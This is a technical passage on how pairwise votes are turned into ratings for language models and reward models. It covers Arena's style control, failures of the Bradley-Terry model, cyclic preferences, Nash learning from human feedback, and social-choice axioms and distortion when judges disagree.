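Randomising the order is even easier for two answers side by side, since either one can go on the left without any harm to the site. If each language model appears on each side about half the time, a preference for the left acts like home advantage in a balanced schedule. It makes the gaps between ratings slightly too small but favours no model. In data for a reward model, where most pairs have only one vote, the same preference adds noise to the votes without favouring any kind of answer.

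The effect of an answer's position can be small. On SciArena, answer B won 9,392 votes and answer A won 9,107. If the site assigns the two labels at random, B's position was worth about 5 Elo points, and a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time without any position effect. Showing the answers in random order keeps the effect, whatever its size, from systematically favoring either model.

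### Style control

A site can't correct for length or formatting by shuffling, because they are part of the answers. Arena's method, called style control, comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds four covariates to the batch fit, which are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the covariate is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

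and the other three have the same form. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. After converting the covariates to a common scale, LMSYS fitted

P(A wins) = σ(s − t + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where each γ measures how much a feature affects the votes. The strengths s and t now estimate how the two language models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

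The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation added 43 Elo points, enough to win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. The same advantage in lists, headings or bold text added 3 to 5 points. Each coefficient depends on which other features are in the fit. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

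The next table shows how some overall ranks changed in August 2024. Models could share a rank.

| Language model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length has a larger coefficient than formatting, but controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone. This can happen because a model's rating changes by the coefficient multiplied by how far its style differs from its opponents'. On hard prompts, controlling for style raised Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th and lowered Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th.

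In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the Bradley-Terry model. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a negative tone −0.043, while emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

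A set of constants does not fully describe how tone affected win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also did so 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think the second result reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. A harsh tone is part of a good answer to such prompts, so a correction that treats tone as separate from quality would penalize a model for following instructions.

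### Deciding what counts as quality

The same problem affects length. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Style control with LMSYS's coefficient subtracts 43 points, leaving 27. If the extra text is padding that makes an answer look thorough, 27 is the better estimate of A's lead. If A's answers are longer because they explain steps that B leaves out, 70 is the better estimate. The votes could be identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which estimate is right.

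People don't consider home advantage a skill, and the league's schedule decides who plays at home. Length is harder to separate from skill because a language model determines the length of its own answers, and the ability that makes an answer good may also make it long. LMSYS acknowledged this, noting that step-by-step reasoning could increase both length and quality. It called its analysis observational and planned randomized trials. A trial could measure the effect of padding by showing some judges an answer with padding and others the same answer without it, though someone would still have to decide which sentences are padding.

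Formatting is easier to separate from content, because a site can remove it before anyone votes. SciArena instructs its models to write plain text and has another language model make the formatting consistent. Length can still affect votes, and Zhao and colleagues fitted a coefficient of 0.141 for it. They compare this with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, 0.27 on Vision Arena, where prompts include images, and 0.33 on Search Arena, where models search the web. They conclude that their data have less length bias. That is plausible, since the judges are researchers, but the questions and answers also differ, so the lower coefficient may instead reflect that extra length is less useful on SciArena.

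In Zhao and colleagues' results, the estimated effect of citations depends on how the covariate is defined. On SciArena, the number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena. Zhao and colleagues then had a language model check whether each citation supported the answer. On SciArena, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradictory ones had a coefficient of −0.154. On Search Arena, voters favored both kinds, with coefficients of 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Subtracting the effect of citations would remove a bias from Search Arena's ratings, but on SciArena it would remove some of the credit that researchers rightly give to well-supported answers.

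Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Controlling for loading time makes sense if the ratings should describe the text alone. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use might prefer ratings that include its effect, because waiting is part of using a chatbot.

### Arena's current method

Arena still uses a batch Bradley-Terry fit with added covariates, and its *FAQ* gives the ease of adding them as one reason for choosing the model. The site computes all its leaderboards with LMArena's open-source package, *Arena-Rank*. The package's examples include professional basketball, so the same code can rate teams and language models.

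The covariates differ between leaderboards and have changed over time, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records. In August 2025, Arena made the plain fit the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, it added two covariates for votes in a new kind of comparison. It had begun turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, often in the middle of a conversation. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

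The organization effect resembles home advantage more than the length effect does, because it depends on the earlier conversation rather than on the new answer. Without a correction, a company whose models people often chat with would have this advantage in more of its comparisons. Some of the advantage may reflect quality, since a user halfway through a task may have good reason to want the next answer in the same style.

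## When preferences do not fit on one scale

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. If every pair meets equally often, each of the three wins half its games, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strengths. It then predicts 50% for every match, although every result is certain. More data wouldn't help, because no set of numbers can put each of the three above the one it beats.

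Card games have similar cycles, but with less certain results. In Hearthstone, a digital card game in which players build their own decks, a fast attacking deck tends to beat a combination deck, which needs many turns to assemble the cards it wins with. The combination deck tends to beat a slow defensive deck because it has time to assemble those cards, and the defensive deck tends to beat the fast attacking deck.

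### Cycles and odds that do not multiply

The model can also fail when the items have a clear order. In the earlier example, A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 (67%) and B beats C at 3 to 1 (75%), so the model requires A to beat C at 6 to 1. The table shows what other results would mean, using the standard definitions given in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026).

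| A's share of wins against C | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 86% | The odds multiply, and the Bradley-Terry model fits |
| 80% | Strong transitivity: the share is at least as high as both 67% and 75% |
| 70% | Moderate transitivity: it is at least as high as the lower of the two |
| 55% | Weak transitivity: A still beats C more often than not |
| 40% | A cycle |

Only the last row is a true cycle. In the three rows above it, the Bradley-Terry probabilities are wrong, but the order A, B, C still shows who usually beats whom.

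Adding the logarithms of the odds for A against B, B against C and C against A detects both kinds of failure. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if and only if this sum is zero around every loop of items. In the 80% row, A's odds against C are 4 to 1, so the sum is ln 2 + ln 3 − ln 4, or 0.41.

The model can rank items wrongly even when the majority preferences form a consistent order. In an example adapted from Xing, A beats B in 60% of votes, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. With 100 votes on each pair, A has 120 wins, B has 128 and C has 52. When all pairs meet equally often, the fitted model ranks items by total wins, so it puts B 21 Elo points ahead of A, even though A beats both B and C.

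Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. Suppose A is the only answer that avoids a subtle error, while C has an obvious fault that A and B both lack. If judges comparing A with C are distracted by, say, A's dull style, the vote may be close even though the difference in quality is large. In the Bradley-Terry model, a close vote always implies a small difference in strength.

### Testing the model on eight datasets

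Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on seven games and on Chatbot Arena votes. They randomly split each dataset into two halves and estimated the players' ratings from the first. They then fitted the model to the second half twice, once on its own and once with the two players' first-half ratings added as covariates. If the model is true, the added ratings should improve the fit only by chance.

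The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the improvement in log-likelihood. Tang and colleagues adjusted for the large number of players, and with that adjustment the statistic would exceed 7.5 by chance only 5% of the time. It was 37 for professional tennis, 2,020 for online chess and 193,411 for Go. They rejected the model in all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for Arena and below 0.0001 for the rest.

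The test did not at first reject Bradley-Terry for Arena and Hearthstone. It did after Tang and colleagues replaced the covariates with ones taken from a model that allows cycles. The rejection is somewhat less convincing because it came on a second attempt, but the new covariates were also better suited to finding cycles.

The original covariates are a weaker test than they seem. Any multiple of the difference between two players' old ratings is itself a difference in strengths, so the plain fit could already include it. Only the sum of the two ratings adds anything new, and it can't favour either player because Tang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair to remove the first-move advantage. The huge statistics for the other six games are therefore hard to attribute to the model's failure, and may partly come from fits that stopped before reaching the maximum.

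A further test added Elo ratings calculated only from earlier games. With steps equivalent to K = 14, it rejected the model in all eight datasets. With K = 1.7, it did not reject the model for StarCraft or renju, a five-in-a-row board game. Current ratings help predict results whenever players improve or decline, so this test can reject the model even if there are no cycles.

Tang and colleagues also compared how well several systems predicted each game from the games before it. Multidimensional Elo gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The pair win rate uses only the two players' record against each other, plus ten imaginary games split evenly. A lower loss means better predictions, and giving each player a 50% chance in every game yields a loss of 0.693.

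| Dataset | Players | Games per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Pair win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 5,013 | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Chess | 184,920 | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6387 | – |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Go | 426,105 | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6372 | – |
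| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo did best of the three in five datasets, although its lead on Arena was tiny. Multidimensional Elo did best in chess and Go, but TrueSkill, which like Elo rates players on one scale, beat it in both. Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck, is the clear exception. Elo was barely better than a coin flip there, and allowing for cycles made that margin about two and a half times as large.

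### Why a wrong model can predict well

Tang and colleagues divide a system's total loss into two parts. One is the loss it would have with the best fixed ratings, chosen after seeing all the games. The other, called regret, is the extra loss from learning the ratings as the games are played. A wrong model has a higher loss even with its best ratings, but a complicated model usually has more regret.

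For Elo, the average regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. Quadrupling the number of games halves this bound. The guarantee requires K to shrink over time, but it holds for any sequence of results, whether or not they follow the Bradley-Terry model. It does not ensure that even the best ratings predict well. In rock-paper-scissors, Elo's predictions would be useless even though its regret would shrink towards zero.

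Richer models have more parameters to estimate. The tennis data contain 190,230 matches, but 7,245 players form 26 million possible pairs, so most players have no record against each other. Multidimensional Elo needs fewer parameters than a model that estimates each pair separately, but its loss function is not convex, so small corrections can lead to a poor solution and are not guaranteed to reach the best one.

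Simulations fit this account. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games between players who had a clear order but whose odds of beating one another didn't multiply as Bradley-Terry requires. Elo predicted best when there were 1,000 players, but the richer models could overtake it when there were 100 and each played ten times as many games. The richer models also overtook Elo in Go when the researchers kept only players with at least 5,000 games.

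On Arena, multidimensional Elo, which can represent cycles, had almost the same loss as Elo, even when both used the best ratings chosen in hindsight. Lack of data can't explain this, because Arena has over 23,000 votes per language model.

### What the fit recovers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) gives a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model is sure to fit. Suppose that for each prompt, the winning answer comes from one source and the losing answer from another, independently. Let p(y) be the probability that the first source produces answer y, and q(y) the probability that the second one does. Among the pairs that contain y and z, the share in which y is the winner is

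p(y)q(z) / (p(y)q(z) + p(z)q(y)) = a / (a + b), with a = p(y)/q(y) and b = p(z)/q(z)

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can arrange this by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. If the strong model writes y three times as often as the weak one does, y has a worth of 3. These scores measure how typical an answer is of the strong model, which may differ from what people prefer. When a judge reads two answers and picks one, nothing guarantees that the winners and losers are independent.

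Pukdee and colleagues also show what the fit recovers when the model is wrong. If y truly beats z with probability p and the model predicts q, the penalty for that pair is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the KL divergence between the two probabilities. With unlimited data, training finds the strengths that make the average penalty as small as possible, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it was compared. The result is the closest set of Bradley-Terry probabilities, in this weighted sense.

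The weights don't affect the fitted worths when the model is true. Teams F, G and H, for example, kept the same worths when H played six times as often. But the weights can change the ranking when the model is false. In the example adapted from Xing, B led A by 21 points. If judges compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, and vote in the same proportions as before, A leads by 16.

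Tang and colleagues construct a more extreme case. Players X and Y would each beat Z in 99% of games, and X would beat Y in 60%. Y plays only Z. X never plays Y or Z, but wins 70% of its games against W, who wins 51% against Z. The fitted model gives X only a 71% chance of beating Z and rates Y 644 Elo points above X. The true probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, so this error can occur without a cycle.

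### Ratings with more than one number

Multidimensional Elo, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives each player a list of numbers. In its simplest form each player has two. If A has (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

P(A beats B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping the players reverses the sign of the expression in brackets, as it should. Give rock the numbers (1.41, 0), scissors (−0.71, 1.22) and paper (−0.71, −1.22), which space them evenly around a circle. Rock then beats scissors with probability σ(1.73), or 85%, and scissors beats paper and paper beats rock with the same probability. If every player's second number is 1, the expression reduces to a₁ − b₁ and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues used a version with eight numbers per player.

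The General Preference Model applies the same idea to single answers. A neural network computes each answer's numbers from the prompt and the answer's text, so the model can compare answers that nobody has judged. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested it on cycles constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on several qualities. This test shows that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that judges' preferences contain them.

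Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness of this design. Suppose an excellent answer beats three others that form a cycle among themselves. With two numbers per answer, everything the excellent answer beats must lie in the half of the circle on one side of it, but three answers in the same half can't form a cycle. More numbers make room for this particular case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed quantity of numbers, some larger cycle will cause the same problem. They therefore add an ordinary score:

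P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z))

Here r is a reward model's score and c is the cyclic term from the General Preference Model. An answer with a high enough r can beat every answer in a cycle.

Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers. The table shows the average score in percent, using the better of two sizes for each of the richer models.

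| Language model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Score plus cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The gains are small, and they may have little to do with cycles, since a ranking is enough to pick the best of four answers. Huang and colleagues emphasize the part of the benchmark where questions have several equally correct answers, on which the Llama score rose from 73.5% to 74.5%. All the scores for that part are multiples of 1/102, so this gain appears to come from a single question.

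For a small set of items, arithmetic can separate the ranked part of the preferences from the cyclic part. Each item's strength is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of items. The ranked part of a pair's log-odds is the difference between the two strengths, and the remainder is the cyclic part. This is the result for the example in which A beat B and C 60% of the time each and B beat C 88% of the time.

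| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B against C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C against A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The cyclic part is large even though the votes contain no cycle, because it includes every departure from the rule that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Researchers can therefore find a "cyclic component" in data where the majority preference for every pair agrees with a single ranking.

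Okahara and colleagues estimate both parts with a Bayesian model whose prior keeps the cyclic part near zero unless the results support a larger value. The model also gives the probability that the data satisfy weak, moderate or strong transitivity, which a leaderboard could use to warn that its ranking is unreliable. So far they have applied it to dominance contests between animals.

### Training a language model without a score

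If preferences between answers form a cycle, no answer in it is best, and it is unclear what a language model should learn to write. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game between two language models that answer the same prompt. Raheja and Pochhi define its goal as a model whose answers are preferred to any other model's at least half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each option a third of the time, because any fixed choice would lose to one of the others.

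When one answer beats all the others, Nash learning's solution is to give that answer. In the example above, it would choose A, which wins 60% of its votes against both B and C, whereas training on Bradley-Terry scores would favour B. The two methods can therefore give different results even without a cycle. Nash learning requires the win probability for each pair of answers. Developers must normally estimate these probabilities with a preference model trained on judged pairs, so errors in that model remain a problem.

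A language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then raises the probability of the answers that win most often, and the process repeats with new answers. Huang and colleagues first gave more weight to the ranked part of the preferences, then gradually increased the weight of the cyclic part. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, their language model won 46.8% of comparisons with a reference model. A version trained with the standard form of this process and Bradley-Terry preferences won 40.9%.

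Training raised the win rate of a larger language model, Gemma 2 9B, on another benchmark from 38.4% to 48.8% with Bradley-Terry preferences and to 52.2% with the full method. Most of the improvement came without any cyclic term. GPT models judged both benchmarks, so the results don't show how much people would prefer the new answers.

### Inconsistent choices by language models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young cite earlier work that reported cycles in the choices of language models acting as judges. For their own study, they asked seven open-weight language models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The questions were which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. Each model compared every pair in a set repeatedly,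 in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. To check whether chance could explain such patterns, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices departed from strong transitivity and compared this with simulated choices from a single ranking with independent noise. In nearly all cases, the departures were larger than chance would produce, even when the team analysed each wording and order separately.

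They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each choice either follows one of several rankings, picked at random, or is a coin flip. The mixture usually predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas. Some of the rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular facts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

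A good fit doesn't show that a language model contains several rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise, which Thurstone's full law allows, could produce similar data. Even if the mixture is right, it describes how these models choose. A person asked the same questions might be more consistent, or inconsistent in other ways.

### Evidence from human judgements

The best evidence about people's votes on language models comes from Arena, and it mostly concerns odds that don't multiply as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%.

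To measure how general this is, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the difference in strength by a factor k:

P(A beats B) = σ(k(s − t))

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. Under Thurstone's full law, correlated performance between related models would produce this effect.

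The size of the effect depends on how the analysis handles ties, which are also more common between related models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, the three factors fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. General preference models, which can represent cycles, were almost no better at predicting votes they hadn't seen.

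Xing found a cyclic part in Arena's log-odds that was larger than chance would produce. Related models alone could account for some of it, since log-odds can have a cyclic part even without a true cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) counted cases in Arena votes where a majority preferred model A to model B and a majority preferred B to C. A Bradley-Terry ranking placed the models in the order A, B, C in 77% of these cases. The other 23% can't all be read as cycles, because some majorities between closely matched models are due to chance, and a ranking based on every opponent can reverse a genuine majority even when no cycle exists.

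Even a well-established cycle among Arena's votes wouldn't show that any person's preferences are cyclic. Majority votes can form a cycle when judges disagree with each other, even if each judge ranks the answers consistently. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Combining different kinds of prompts can also produce a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks three language models, from best to worst, as A, B, C on coding; B, C, A on writing; and C, A, B on mathematics. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of votes, although the judge is consistent on every prompt.

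One person can also have cyclic preferences about answers to a single prompt. A judge might prefer shorter answers except when a longer one is clearly more accurate. Suppose A is short, B is longer and slightly more accurate, and C is longer and slightly more accurate than B. The judge overlooks the small differences in accuracy and prefers A to B and B to C, but notices the larger difference between A and C and prefers C to A. Amos Tversky reported cycles of this kind in 1969, in experiments where people chose between gambles.

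None of the Arena studies can show how common this is with answers from language models. That would require the same person to judge each pair among three answers to the same prompt several times. The repetition is necessary because random judgments of three equally good answers form a cycle a quarter of the time.

The difference between these causes matters for reward models. Cycles that come from mixing prompts affect a leaderboard, which gives each language model one strength for all prompts, but not an ordinary reward model, which scores answers to each prompt separately. Odds that don't multiply could still affect a reward model, because its training data often pair two answers from the same language model, and these may be as closely related as any two items on a leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that judges also separate such answers more sharply than one set of scores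 allows, but Arena's votes can't test this.

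## Judges who disagree and judges who change

Preferences between two answers vary from person to person, while a checkmate is the same for everyone. The randomness in chess results comes from players performing better on some days than others, but the randomness in human feedback comes from both disagreement between people and inconsistency in each person's choices.

The plain Bradley-Terry model gives the same ratings whether judges disagree with one another or change their own answers. Suppose answer A wins 70% of its votes against answer B. Every judge might pick A seven times in ten, or 70% of judges might always pick A while the rest always pick B. The fitted lead is 147 Elo points in both cases. Asking each judge twice would reveal the difference, because undecided judges would repeat their answer only 58% of the time, while divided judges would always repeat it. Most datasets have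 one vote per pair, so developers can't run this check. The difference matters to users because A is the better choice for everyone if the judges are undecided, but if they are divided, the same 30% would prefer B every time.

Pooling the votes of different people can also make the model fit badly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even if one family of models explains every individual's choices, it may not explain the population's. Suppose half the judges prefer A to B at odds of 9 to 1 and B to C at 9 to 1, and therefore A to C at 81 to 1. The other half have no preference and pick at random. The pooled votes give A 70% against B, B 70% against C, and A 74% against C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two 70% shares would imply 84% for A against C, so the model doesn't fit the pooled votes even though it fits each judge exactly.

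### A majority winner in second place

Now suppose that judges never contradict themselves, and that 55% of them rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst while 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry fit still puts B 92 Elo points ahead of A.

| Comparison | Share of votes | Share predicted by the fit |
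|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% for A | 37% for A |
| A against C | 55% for A | 73% for A |
| B against C | 100% for B | 82% for B |

The fit ranks the answers by total wins, as it always does when all pairs meet equally often. The shares add up to 1.45 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C. B gains more than A from the comparisons with C, because every judge prefers B to C but only 55% prefer A to C. Removing C from the data would put A first, even though no judge ranks C first.

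This ranking is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed it for elections. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. With 100 voters, B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45, the same totals as before.

Voters can also sometimes gain by voting falsely under the Borda count. Suppose that 36 of the 55 voters who like A best claim to prefer C to B. B's total falls to 109 points and C's rises to 81, so A wins with 110. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that judges who supply training data have the same incentive to misreport their preferences. That incentive is weak for a paid judge with no stake in the result, but a voter who wants a particular model to win might act on it.

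### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge received or a momentary lapse of attention. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count over all these contexts if every pair is equally likely to come up and the model can give each answer any score.

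They illustrate the danger with an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users are in this majority, and that including the information lowers the benefit to each of them by 1 unit but raises it by 20 for each low-income student. The average benefit then rises by 3.2 units. But 80% of votes go against including the information, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

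More votes wouldn't help. If the information were worth only 2 units to each low-income student, leaving it out would be better on average, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also measured the effect of hidden context in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Judges chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other, but an ordinary reward model gets no information about which criterion a judge used. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

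| Training data and method | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row gives each answer a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. If the judges' two objectives conflict over an answer, its distribution is wide. The cautious rule ranks answers by the score that each has only a 1% chance of falling below. Without this rule, ranking by the distributions chose the harmful answer in 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary reward model did. Another version gives each answer a normal distribution, which amounts to Thurstone's law without the correlation, and computes the means and standard deviations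 from the text.

### Voting axioms

Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, evaluate voting methods against axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable method should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers one answer to another, the final ranking must place the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the method must produce that ranking.

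In the example of A, B and C, the majority ranking is A, B, C, so the Bradley-Terry fit violates majority consistency. It satisfies Pareto optimality, because it ranks B above C, as every judge does. The Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality when each answer can have its own score.

Reward models compute scores from shared features, and Ge and colleagues prove that this can violate Pareto optimality too. Their proof covers scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features, and it holds even if judges vote equally often on every pair. It applies to many losses besides the Bradley-Terry one.

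For example, suppose 60% of judges like long answers and 40% dislike them, but everybody likes clarity. Each judge adds or subtracts 1 for every unit of length, adds 0.5 for every unit of clarity, and picks the answer with the higher total.

| Answer | Length | Clarity | Total for the 60% | Total for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.54 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
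| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair splits 60 to 40, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. Y's score requires a weight of 0.27 on length. With that weight alone, X would score 0.81, which is too high, so the fit lowers it with a weight of −0.27 on clarity. Every judge likes clarity, but the reward model now penalizes it. A new answer as short as Z but clearer would score below Z, even though every judge would prefer it. If the new answer is only very slightly clearer, adding the judges' unanimous votes for it to the training data doesn't correct the order.

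The theorem shows such failures are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are in large reward models, whose features also change during training. Ge and colleagues designed a method that satisfies both axioms. It is based on Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a more practical algorithm, which broke the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model did. The algorithm also works with incomplete rankings and with majority preferences that form a cycle.

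Other fixes keep the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding near-copies of C to the example would increase B's lead, because B beats each copy in every vote, while A beats it in only 55% of votes. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a 2025 result that suitable weights in the loss can make the ranking robust to such copies.

### The case for the Borda count

Breaking majority consistency isn't always a fault. In the example, every judge ranks B first or second, but 45% rank A last. Someone choosing one answer for everybody might reasonably prefer B.

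Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in the judges' own rankings, so a judge with strong feelings has no more influence than one with mild feelings. This is harmful in the Pell Grant case, because the students who need the information care far more than those who find it a nuisance. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would let a small group with extreme preferences decide what everyone gets.

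They also prove that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if each judge's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition is plausible for two competent summaries of an article, but it fails when one answer divides people and another doesn't.

Ge and colleagues make a related distinction between judges who are all trying to estimate the same truth, such as which of two explanations contains an error, and judges who disagree because their values differ. Maximum likelihood is a natural way to combine votes in the first case but is harder to justify in the second. Most preference data contain both kinds of question.

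### How much average benefit pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a ratio called distortion. This is the highest average benefit that any choice of answers could give, divided by the average benefit that a training method achieves, in the worst case for that method. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of the benefit that was possible.

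They assume that each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A user who values two answers at u and v picks the first with probability σ(β(u − v)), where β measures how reliably choices follow values. With β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

Suppose that 19% of users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The 19% almost always vote for A. The 81% care little and often vote for A by chance, but there are enough of them to give B 50.5% of the vote. B wins even though its average value is 0.081, less than half of A's 0.19. This happens because, under the logistic curve, a tenfold increase in how much users care, from 0.1 to 1, raises the probability that they vote for the answer they prefer only from 62% to 99%.

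If each user gives only one vote, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 for β = 5. Without a limit on how far training can move the language model, the distortion of the Borda count is at least about β when β is large, and it grows no faster than β². Nash learning, which looks for answers that hold their own against any alternative, gets down to about β/2, the best possible.

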